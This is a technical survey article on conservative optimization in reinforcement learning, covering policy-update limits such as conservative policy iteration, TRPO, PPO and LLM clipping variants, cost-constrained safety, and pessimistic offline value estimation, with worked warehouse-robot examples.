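# Conservative optimization in safe reinforcement learning, and conservatism as a design attitude

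## What conservative optimization is, and the errors it guards against

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Within it, "conservative optimization" refers to a family of methods rather than a single algorithm. Some limit how much the agent's behaviour can change in one round of learning, and others lower the estimated value of actions for which the agent has little evidence.

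A method is conservative in the technical sense if it limits updates or penalises uncertain estimates so that a stated quantity, such as the reward lost in one update, stays within a bound under stated assumptions. People also use the word informally for a general preference for caution in designing or running a system, without specifying a quantity to bound.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution of starting states. For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, the state is where it stands and what it carries, the actions are the moves it can make, and each delivery earns a reward. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on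 the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

Later rewards usually count for less. A reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward received now. The agent's task is to find a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $J(\pi)$.

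*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines three other quantities that most methods also need. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is that expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the robot can expect 20 points from a junction, but 22 if it turns left there and then carries on as usual, turning left has an advantage of +2. In a problem of realistic size, the agent has to estimate these quantities, typically with a neural network, and the estimates contain errors.

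The source of the data also matters. In online learning, the current policy keeps collecting fresh experience. Off-policy methods also reuse experience from earlier policies, though they normally keep collecting more. Offline learning, the subject of Levine, Kumar and colleagues' tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), starts from a fixed dataset produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. The agent does not act until training is over, which is attractive in health care or driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

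Reward alone is often an awkward way to specify what an agent must avoid. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people nearby while it learns. They use a constrained Markov decision process, which measures cost separately from reward and limits it. The agent maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le \kappa$, where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost and $\kappa$ is the limit. If the designers of a delivery robot subtracted a collision penalty from the reward instead, enough extra deliveries could offset a collision. The separate limit rules out any policy whose expected cost exceeds $\kappa$, however many deliveries it makes.

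### Old data and a new policy

A classical way to improve a policy is the greedy step: in every state, switch to the action with the highest advantage. With exact advantages this never makes the policy worse. With estimates it can, and the reason lies in an identity whose proof goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002):

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

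Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in each state. So the gain from an update is an average over the states the *new* policy visits, but the agent has data only on the old policy's visits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the old policy's trajectories alone are not enough to calculate how a different candidate performs. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the usual substitute, which averages over the states the old policy visited and ignores how the visits will change.

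This substitute can even have the wrong sign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the warehouse robot spends 99 per cent of its time in the aisles and 1 per cent in the loading bay, so it has few records from the bay. A candidate policy cuts through the bay to save time, and in the aisles that choice has a true advantage of +1. In the bay, the candidate drives too fast because the few fast runs on record happened to end well, and that choice has a true advantage of −10.

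The candidate scores 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89 when averaged over the old policy's visits, which looks like a clear improvement. But the candidate spends half its time in the bay because of its shortcuts, so it scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 when averaged over its own visits. Its serious mistake in the bay barely affected the first average because the old policy was rarely there.

The name for this mismatch, between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy would meet, is distribution shift.

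The standard guarantee for a greedy step under such conditions, which Kakade and Langford quote, is weak. If the value estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, the new policy's value falls by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ is 198. An error of one per cent of the largest possible value, even in a single state, then makes the guarantee empty, because the permitted loss exceeds the most the policy could lose. Repeating the step may not help either. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* describe the failure as an oscillation in which the agent fits its estimates to the states that one policy visits, switches to a policy that visits others, refits there, and switches back.

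Distribution shift can also destroy a good initial policy when an agent trained offline begins to act and learn online, as *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes. The agent reaches states and takes actions that the dataset lacks, where its value estimates can be very inaccurate, and then updates its policy using those estimates. The danger is greater when the dataset is narrow, for instance because a single policy produced all of it.

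### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Overestimation is a separate problem that comes from taking the largest of several noisy estimates. It can arise even when the states the agent visits don't change.

Suppose a state offers $m$ actions, each with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent random error drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is too high on average. All $m$ estimates lie below a number $x$ in that range with probability $((1+x)/2)^m$, so the highest averages $(m-1)/(m+1)$, the figure that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) give in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If the agent uses the highest estimate as the state's value, it overestimates that value on average by about 0.33 with two actions, 0.6 with four, and about 0.82 with ten.

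Overestimation can occur even when the errors are not random. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that if all $m$ actions have the same true value, and the estimates are right on average across the actions but not all correct, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the mean squared error. With two actions, for example, if one estimate is half a point too low, the other must be half a point too high, and the agent picks the action with the higher estimate.

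Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this maximum inside its own training target. After an action $a$ in state $s$ that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. An overestimate in one state therefore raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this feedback loop and also uses the name "optimizer's curse". In practice the errors differ from one action to the next, so they can change the ranking of actions. If every value rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the errors would do no harm.

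Overestimation also does harm in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues examined DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network, on Atari video games. The games were deterministic, which should have favoured accurate estimates, but in the six games they plot, the estimated values ended up well above the rewards the agent collected. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, scores dropped as it began. Their remedy uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it, so that an overestimate that gets an action chosen does not also inflate its value. This helped, though the second set was a delayed copy of the first and shared many of its errors. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two functions on different samples, reduced overestimation further, and beat the earlier method on 47 of 57 games. Both methods try to remove the bias, whereas conservative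 methods deliberately push estimates below the truth.

An agent that learns online has some protection against overestimation, because it tries the action it overrates and sees the result. Researchers make use of this by adding a bonus to uncertain actions so that the agent explores them. An offline agent cannot test its estimates this way. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the Q-function trains only on actions in the dataset, while the policy searches for the action with the highest estimate. The policy therefore drifts towards actions that the behaviour policy did not take and whose estimated values are far too high. Overestimation and distribution shift then reinforce each other, because maximising the estimate moves the policy away from the data.

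### Limit the update, or penalise the estimate

The remedy for misleading old data is to limit the update. If the new policy stays close to the old one, it visits much the same states, and the old average remains a usable guide. Conservative policy iteration, the algorithm in Kakade and Langford's paper, limits the update by mixing a small share of the greedy policy into the current one. The two policies have to be very close, however. A bound in the lecture slides limits the shift in state visits to at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest shift in action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound would still allow almost half of the visits to change when half a per cent of the probability moves in every state.

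Pessimism counters overestimation by penalising value estimates. Where evidence is thin, the agent ranks options by a low estimate of their value, so it no longer chooses an action merely because its value was greatly overestimated. Conservative Q-learning, a method from Kumar and colleagues, trains the Q-function so that a policy's expected value under it is below the policy's true value.

Limiting the update does not correct a wrong estimate. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object that the guarantees for cautious updates depend on accurate values for every state and action. This objection fits Schulman and colleagues, who assume exact advantages in their ideal algorithm, but it seems too strong for Kakade and Langford's theorem, which requires the candidate's advantage only on average over the states that the old policy visits. Eshwar and colleagues keep the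 full greedy step and instead change the evaluation so that, given a suitable starting estimate, the estimated values never exceed the true ones.

In offline learning, both errors are present at once, so it is less clear which kind of method guards against which error. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two kinds of method for handling distribution shift in this setting. One keeps the learned policy near the behaviour policy, and the other learns a value function that lies below the true one.

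### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers often promise safety from these methods, but they use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that expected reward does not fall from one update to the next, which Schulman and colleagues prove for their ideal algorithm. It can mean that the policy performs no worse than a known baseline policy. It can also mean that the policy does not exceed a cost limit.

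The warehouse example shows how much these differ. Suppose an existing hand-written program delivers 80 parcels a day, and the site tolerates an average of 5 damage points a day.

- A learned policy goes from 90 parcels and 3 points to 95 parcels and 9 points. Its reward has not fallen and it beats the baseline, but it breaches the cost limit.
- A later update brings it to 85 parcels and 4 points. It now respects the limit and still beats the baseline, but its reward has fallen.
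- Another policy starts at 40 parcels and improves with every update until it reaches 60. Its reward has never fallen, and it has been below the baseline the whole time.

A guarantee of one kind therefore does not imply another. Achiam and colleagues need two separate results for their algorithm, one that bounds the loss of reward in an update and one that bounds the excess over the cost limit. Pessimism about reward does not keep an agent safe either. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) warn that conservative Q-learning by itself might lead to unsafe exploration. They reverse the penalty to overestimate the probability of failure, because underestimating a cost is the dangerous mistake. The distinction between reward and cost also matters when an agent must learn from a fixed dataset under a cost limit, which is the offline problem that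 *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses.

A policy can meet its cost limit and still be unsafe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates expected, probabilistic and state-wise safety quantities, and the standard constrained problem uses the expected one. If striking a person counts as 500 damage points, a robot that strikes someone one day in a hundred, and does no other damage, averages 5 points a day, so it meets any daily limit of 5 points or more. To account for such rare but severe harm, designers can replace the expected cost with a measure of the worst outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions one such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes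 states that are safe at present from states that stay safe under the policy. A robot moving at full speed one metre from a wall is safe at present, but it will not stay safe if it cannot stop in time.

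## Limiting how far a policy may change in one update

Conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford's algorithm, gives the greedy policy a small share $\alpha$ in the new one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{greedy}}(a|s)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the warehouse robot makes the greedy choice on about one step in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. The next update mixes in a little of another greedy policy, so the weights of older policies shrink but never reach zero. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) attributes the word "conservative" to this gradual mixing.

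If the greedy policy looks good on the old policy's data and the step size $\alpha$ is small enough, the new policy provably earns more expected reward than the old one.

### Why the penalty is quadratic

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, an identity for the gain from an update. The advantage of an action is the average, over possible next states, of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. This is the reward the action brings, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Summing these terms along a run of the new policy, with weight $\gamma^t$ on step $t$, leaves only $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - V^\pi(s_0)$, because the value of each state after $s_0$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average of this sum over runs is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, the gain from the update.

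Let $g(s)$ be the average advantage of the new policy's choices in state $s$, measured with the old policy's values. In this notation, the true gain and its usual substitute, the surrogate gain, differ only in whose visits they average over:

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}[g(s)], \qquad \text{surrogate gain} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}[g(s)]$$

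Schulman and colleagues point out that the surrogate and the true reward have the same slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore improves the true reward, but the slope doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

That depends on the size of $g$ and on how much the visits shift. The old policy's actions have an average advantage of zero in every state, so the mixture's $g(s)$ is $\alpha$ times the greedy policy's average advantage in that state. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of that average in any state, $g$ is never larger than $\alpha\varepsilon$.

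Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the old and new visit distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The visits can differ at a given step because they already differed one step earlier, or because the two policies just acted differently. Therefore $D \le \gamma(D + \alpha)$, which rearranges to $D \le \gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, the same limit as in the lecture slides. *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (Iwaki and Asada, 2017) proves a similar limit by separating the same two causes.

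The averages of $g$ under two distributions differ by at most $2D$ times the largest absolute value of $g$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where $L$ is the old policy's expected reward plus the surrogate gain. Schulman and colleagues state Kakade and Langford's bound in this form, which is slightly weaker than the original but simpler.

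The penalty is quadratic in $\alpha$ because the surrogate is wrong only to the extent that the agent both reaches different states and acts differently in them. Each effect is proportional to $\alpha$, so their product is proportional to $\alpha^2$. The surrogate gain is proportional to $\alpha$, so it exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough.

The bound also determines the best step size. If the greedy policy's advantage, averaged over the states the old policy visits, is $\bar{A}$, the certified gain is largest at $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\bar{A}/(4\gamma\varepsilon)$, where it equals $\bar{A}^2/(8\gamma\varepsilon)$. The algorithm that Scherrer analyses uses this formula with two precautions. It replaces $\varepsilon$ with the largest value any policy could have, and it subtracts a margin from $\bar{A}$ because the agent can only estimate it.

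Limiting each update makes the algorithm slow. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible value is 100. If the algorithm runs until the average advantage is at most 1, Scherrer's upper bound on the number of updates is about 713,000. This is a worst case, but Scherrer also calls the algorithm very slow in practice. Direct policy iteration, which takes the full greedy step every time, needs exponentially fewer updates to approach its own guarantee. However, that guarantee can be vacuous when the conservative algorithm's is not, because it depends on how strongly *any* sequence of policies could concentrate visits in a few states. For the conservative algorithm, only the states that the optimal policy visits matter. Scherrer adds that a fixed $\alpha$, such as 0.1, works well in practice.

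### The certified step in numbers

Mixtures become awkward when the policy is a neural network, because the agent must keep every network in the mixture. Schulman and colleagues therefore extended the bound to any new policy. In their version, $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the worst action to the best can change a state's average advantage by up to $2\alpha\varepsilon$, twice as much as before, so the penalty doubles to $4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

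Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The surrogate gain is then at most $200\alpha$, and the penalty is $39{,}600\alpha^2$.

| $\alpha$ | Surrogate gain, at most | Penalty | Certified gain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.96 | none |
| 0.1 | 20 | 396 | none |

The bound guarantees an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.005, and the largest gain it guarantees is about 0.25. Since no advantage exceeds 1, a new policy could in principle gain up to 100, so the guaranteed gain from one update is at most about 0.25% of that. Even this assumes the most favourable surrogate gain. If the surrogate gain is a tenth as large, the largest guaranteed gain falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.0025.

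An update that exceeds the threshold may still be a good one. The bound has to hold for the worst environment with these values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, and most environments are less adverse. This is presumably why Scherrer's fixed step of 0.1 can work even though it is twenty times the threshold.

### What TRPO and PPO give up

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from Schulman and colleagues, measures the change in the policy with the KL divergence, which is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ for two distributions $p$ and $q$. The KL divergence is at least the square of the total variation distance, so the bound still holds if $\alpha^2$ is replaced with the largest KL divergence in any state.

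In the ideal version, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes the surrogate minus this penalty. This quantity equals $J(\pi)$ for the old policy, so its maximum is at least $J(\pi)$. The new policy's true expected reward is at least as high as that maximum, so expected reward never falls from one update to the next.

Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from the theory would make the steps very small, so their practical algorithm replaces it with a user-set limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence. It also differs from the ideal algorithm by applying that limit to the average over visited states, since a separate constraint for every state would be impractical, and by estimating the advantages from sampled runs.

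Each change weakens the proof. A limit of $\delta = 0.01$ allows a total variation distance of about 0.07, even if it holds in every state. The penalty is then about 198 and the surrogate gain at most 14, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Averaging lets the policy change sharply in rare states. The warehouse robot spends 1 per cent of its time in the loading bay, so an average of 0.01 allows a KL divergence of 1 there if nothing changes elsewhere. A robot that always drove slowly in the bay could switch to driving slowly only 37 per cent of the time.

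In experiments, these departures did less damage than the theory would suggest. Schulman and colleagues report that the average constraint performed about as well as the strict one, and that TRPO tended to improve steadily, with little tuning, on simulated walking and swimming and on Atari games. These results are evidence about those tasks, but the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which a group led by Schulman introduced in 2017, simplifies further and drops the constraint altogether. For each sampled action it computes the ratio $r$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and it maximises the average of

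$$\min\left(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. With $c = 0.2$ and an old probability of 0.5, the objective rewards raising the probability of a good action up to 0.6, but not beyond. For a bad action it rewards lowering the probability to 0.4, and again no further.

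Clipping does not keep every ratio within the range. If it did, the KL divergence would be small, at most about $c^2/2$, or 0.02 here, according to a local approximation in *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A network shares its parameters across states, so a step that makes one action more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Once a ratio has left the range in the direction its advantage favours, the gradient for that sample is zero, so the clipped term does not push the ratio back.

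Researchers have known of this gap for some time. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) calls clipping a crude approximation of a trust region, citing Wang and colleagues (2019, 2020). It also cites Engstrom and colleagues (2020), among others, on PPO's sensitivity to implementation details. If such details explain much of PPO's performance, its success is weak evidence that clipping acts as a trust region.

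### When the values are approximate

Even the ideal version of TRPO assumes exact advantages. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) try to recover a guarantee for each update without that assumption. A tabular agent stores a separate value for every state and action, which is impossible in large problems. In those problems, the agent has to choose its estimate from a limited class of functions, which may not contain the true values.

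Conservative reliable policy iteration (CRPI) accepts an estimate $f$ only if, for every state and action, $f(s,a)$ is at most the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $f$ one step later. Applying the policy's Bellman equation repeatedly to such an estimate never lowers it and converges to the true Q-function, so $f$ can never lie above the true Q-function. Among the estimates that pass this test and are nowhere lower than the previous estimate, the agent takes the one farthest from the previous estimate. It then mixes in the greedy policy, with a weight that maximises a lower bound which is again quadratic in the weight.

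CRPI's guarantee is somewhat weaker than improvement. As Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge, it bounds the new policy's reward relative to $f$, the low estimate of the old policy's value, rather than the true value. The new policy can be worse than the old one, as long as it stays above a floor that never falls from one update to the next.

CRPI was tested on two small problems with known dynamics. In an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, ordinary conservative policy iteration estimated values accurately but did not turn those estimates into better policies. The version of CRPI that keeps the cautious evaluation but takes the full greedy step had the best average results. CRPI itself was competitive but varied more between runs. In the second problem, a chain of 50 states with rewards in only two of them, the full-step version again did best on average, and ordinary conservative policy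 iteration did poorly because it learned so slowly. The larger tests, on simulated robots, used only the full-step version. On this evidence, cautious evaluation contributed more than the small step did.

### Clipping in language models

Many language model developers use PPO-style clipping. In this setting, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For math problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), keeps the clipping and estimates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

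A fixed range for the ratio affects common and rare tokens very differently. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08. With $c = 0.2$, the objective rewards an increase of at most 0.016, even if the token starts a much better solution. To permit an increase of 0.4, $c$ would have to be about 5, which would place no upper limit on a token whose probability is already 0.8.

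BandPO instead calculates the range for each token from a single limit on the KL divergence. With its formula and a limit of 0.1, the token at 0.08 may rise to about 0.25, whereas fixed clipping stops it at 0.096. The token at 0.8 may rise to about 0.935, which is less than the 0.96 that fixed clipping allows. By the standard of this trust region, then, the fixed range is too tight for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. Li, Wang and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also report that the model's choices narrowed less during training.

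Other researchers replace clipping because its gradient vanishes outside the range. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a quadratic penalty:

$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2c}(r-1)^2$$

For a good action, the quadratic objective is highest at $r = 1 + c$, where clipping would take effect. Beyond that point it falls, so the gradient pushes the ratio back down. The difference from clipping shows when the model trains repeatedly on the same responses and drifts away from the policy that generated them. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by sixteen in most configurations. The quadratic version stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, although its reward rose more slowly at first.

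Becker and colleagues go furthest towards an exact trust region. For each token, their method (TROLL) finds the distribution closest to the one the updated model proposes that is still within a set KL divergence of the old distribution. The result is a weighted geometric average of the old and proposed distributions. A vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, but 5 to 10 of them usually hold more than 99.99 per cent of the probability, so the method works with those few. Becker and colleagues report improvements over clipping of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming.

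However, the KL limit is exact only for the distributions used in the training objective. The objective uses the corrected distribution, but the network itself may still produce the uncorrected one. An extra term in the objective pulls the network towards the corrected distribution without forcing it to match, so the limit is only approximate for the model that generates the next batch of responses.

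### Small changes over thousands of tokens

Long responses cause a further problem because small changes accumulate. Suppose the new model gives each token a probability 1 per cent higher than the old model. Every ratio is 1.01, far inside the usual clipping range, so clipping does nothing. After 500 tokens, however, the new model is about 145 times as likely as the old one to have written that text.

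Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, for a response of $T$ tokens, the classical bound allows a gap of up to $T(T-1)\delta$ between the surrogate and the true objective, where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token. The length $T$ takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted bound and enters squared for the same reason: changes build up over the response, and the errors then add up over it. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is already 0.99 at 100 tokens and reaches 1,677 at 4,096 tokens, although the reward never exceeds 1.

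The paper also derives tighter bounds, including one that uses the KL divergence of the whole response, which can be much smaller than $T$ times the worst token's. For a response of 4,096 tokens, if that total is 0.01, the bound falls from 1,677 to 8.2. A similar bound in total variation falls from 839 to 4.1. Both are about 200 times tighter but still too loose to be useful. Even with the total variation bound, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to certify an improvement, when no real gain can exceed 1. With the same divergences, that bound drops below 1 only for responses of fewer than about 1,000 tokens. The paper's claim to the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses therefore fails in its own example.

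All the worst-case bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping cannot control. One reason is that the system that generates the responses often rounds numbers differently from the one that trains the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its component networks, a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 in the generating system and 0.9 in the training system, a ratio of 900. If the response was bad, PPO's minimum selects the *unclipped* term, and the rounding difference causes a huge update.

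Li, Liu and colleagues propose trust region masking, which discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. In their experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems stayed stable with masking, while clipping made the mismatch between the two systems worse and lowered the score. But the proof requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, and masking only checks the contexts that come up. A single discarded response shows that this requirement fails, yet the researchers recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70 per cent, which allows almost 30 per cent of responses to be discarded. Their experiment also used a threshold of 0.05, five hundred times the value in their numerical example. Masking seems useful for stabilising training, but the theorem does not explain why.

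*EPIC*, by contrast, removes the mismatch in the states. For a language model, the state is simply the text so far, so multiplying the ratios of all the tokens up to that point gives exactly how much more likely the new model is to reach it. Weighting each advantage by this product turns the surrogate into the true gain, so no penalty for shifted visits is necessary. But the product can become enormous or vanish, as the example of 145 shows. The practical algorithm therefore takes the $t$-th root of the product at token $t$ and clips the result. This makes training manageable, but the surrogate no longer exactly equals the true gain.

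Li, Wu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with eight updates per batch of responses. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs, their method scored 39.3 per cent. GRPO scored 28.7 per cent, and group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which clips one ratio for the whole response, scored 32.8 per cent. They picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, so all these scores are probably somewhat too high. Their method had a much smaller lead over a GRPO variant that widens the upper clipping limit and reuses the recorded choice of components, scoring 38.1 per cent against 36.8 per cent.

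Developers have not settled on one approach either. According to *EPIC*, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip token by token, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld, also from 2026, clip at the level of the whole response.

### What the guarantee covers

When the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only expected reward under the reward function that the designers wrote. Expected reward is an average over runs, so a particular run can still go badly. Each update is also limited only relative to the previous policy, so after many updates the policy may be very far from where it started. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model instead penalizes divergence from the same model at every update.

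The guarantee covers danger only if the reward function measures it, which is why constrained policy optimization needs a separate bound on cost. A small change in probabilities can also have large consequences. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward counts deliveries but not collisions, and an update moves 0.25 per cent of the probability in every state to a reckless shortcut that the old policy never took. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is the step size at which the certified gain can be largest. Over 100 steps, the robot has about a 22 per cent chance of taking the shortcut at least once.

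## Penalising value estimates that the data do not support

Small updates do not correct wrong value estimates, and an offline agent cannot test those estimates. Pessimistic methods therefore lower an action's estimated value, with larger reductions where the data support it less.

### Estimate minus uncertainty

In an invented example, the warehouse robot makes a single decision, with no later consequences, between the main aisle and a shortcut. Its log holds 100 trips, 95 through the aisle and 5 through the shortcut. The average recorded reward is 1.0 for the aisle and 1.3 for the shortcut. The true averages are 1.0 and 0.7. The recorded average for the shortcut is too high because those five trips happened to go well.

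An agent that picks the higher recorded average takes the shortcut and loses 0.3 on every trip. If the reward for a single trip has a standard deviation of 1, the average of $n$ trips has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.10 for the aisle and 0.45 for the shortcut. If the agent subtracts two standard errors from each average, it gets 0.79 for the aisle and 0.41 for the shortcut, and stays in the aisle. Each of these reduced values is a lower confidence bound, which the true average probably exceeds.

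*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents pessimism as the online exploration bonus, subtracted instead of added. An online agent that adds two standard errors to each value estimate rates the shortcut at 2.19 and the aisle at 1.21, so it tries the shortcut first.

The guarantee for the pessimistic choice takes one line to prove. Let $r(a)$ be the true average reward of action $a$, $\hat r(a)$ the estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ the amount subtracted, and assume that every estimate is within $\Gamma(a)$ of the truth. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest lower bound and $b$ is any other action, then

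$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(b) - \Gamma(b) \;\ge\; r(b) - 2\Gamma(b)$$

The chosen action is therefore at most $2\Gamma(b)$ worse than $b$, a bound that depends only on the uncertainty about $b$. If $b$ is the aisle, the agent does at most 0.41 worse per trip than it would by taking the aisle, however uncertain its value estimate for the shortcut is.

Adding many more barely tried routes to the log would weaken this only slightly. All the intervals have to hold at once, so they must be wider when there are more of them. Intervals of plus or minus two standard errors cover two actions together about 91 per cent of the time. Covering 100 actions together with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3.5 standard errors.

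### Why coverage of a good policy is enough

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this reasoning to decisions that follow one another over $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right] - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

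The algorithm estimates the value of each action in a state as the estimated reward plus the estimated average value of the next state, minus a penalty. It then clips the result to the range of possible values and chooses the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The next state's value already includes its own penalty, so penalties add up along a route through several states with little data.

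The penalty has to exceed the error of this one-step estimate for every state, action and step at once, with probability at least $1-\xi$. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The average on the right is over the states and actions that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would visit from $s$.

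To prove this, Jin and colleagues separate the errors along the learned policy's path from those along the optimal policy's path. Errors on the learned policy's path are the dangerous ones, since they may be why the agent chose that path. They call this spurious correlation. Under pessimism, every error on that path is an underestimate, so these errors cannot add to the loss. That leaves only the error along the optimal policy's path, which is at most $2\Gamma_h$ at each step.

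The argument works for any policy in place of $\pi^*$, optimal or not, just as $b$ could be any action. A pessimistic agent can therefore do nearly as well as a good policy that the log covers thoroughly, even if almost everything else is missing. Earlier analyses usually assumed that the data covered all states and actions, which real logs seldom do. Without pessimism, covering one good policy well would not be enough. For example, the robot had 95 records of the aisle, but the agent that relied on the averages still took the shortcut.

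In a problem with a table of states and predictable transitions, each term of the sum is proportional to about $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records at that step of the optimal route. Quadrupling the records along the route roughly halves the bound, and records elsewhere don't affect it. The learned policy can also be much better than the behaviour policy, which may act badly most of the time as long as it takes the good actions often enough to leave a record of them.

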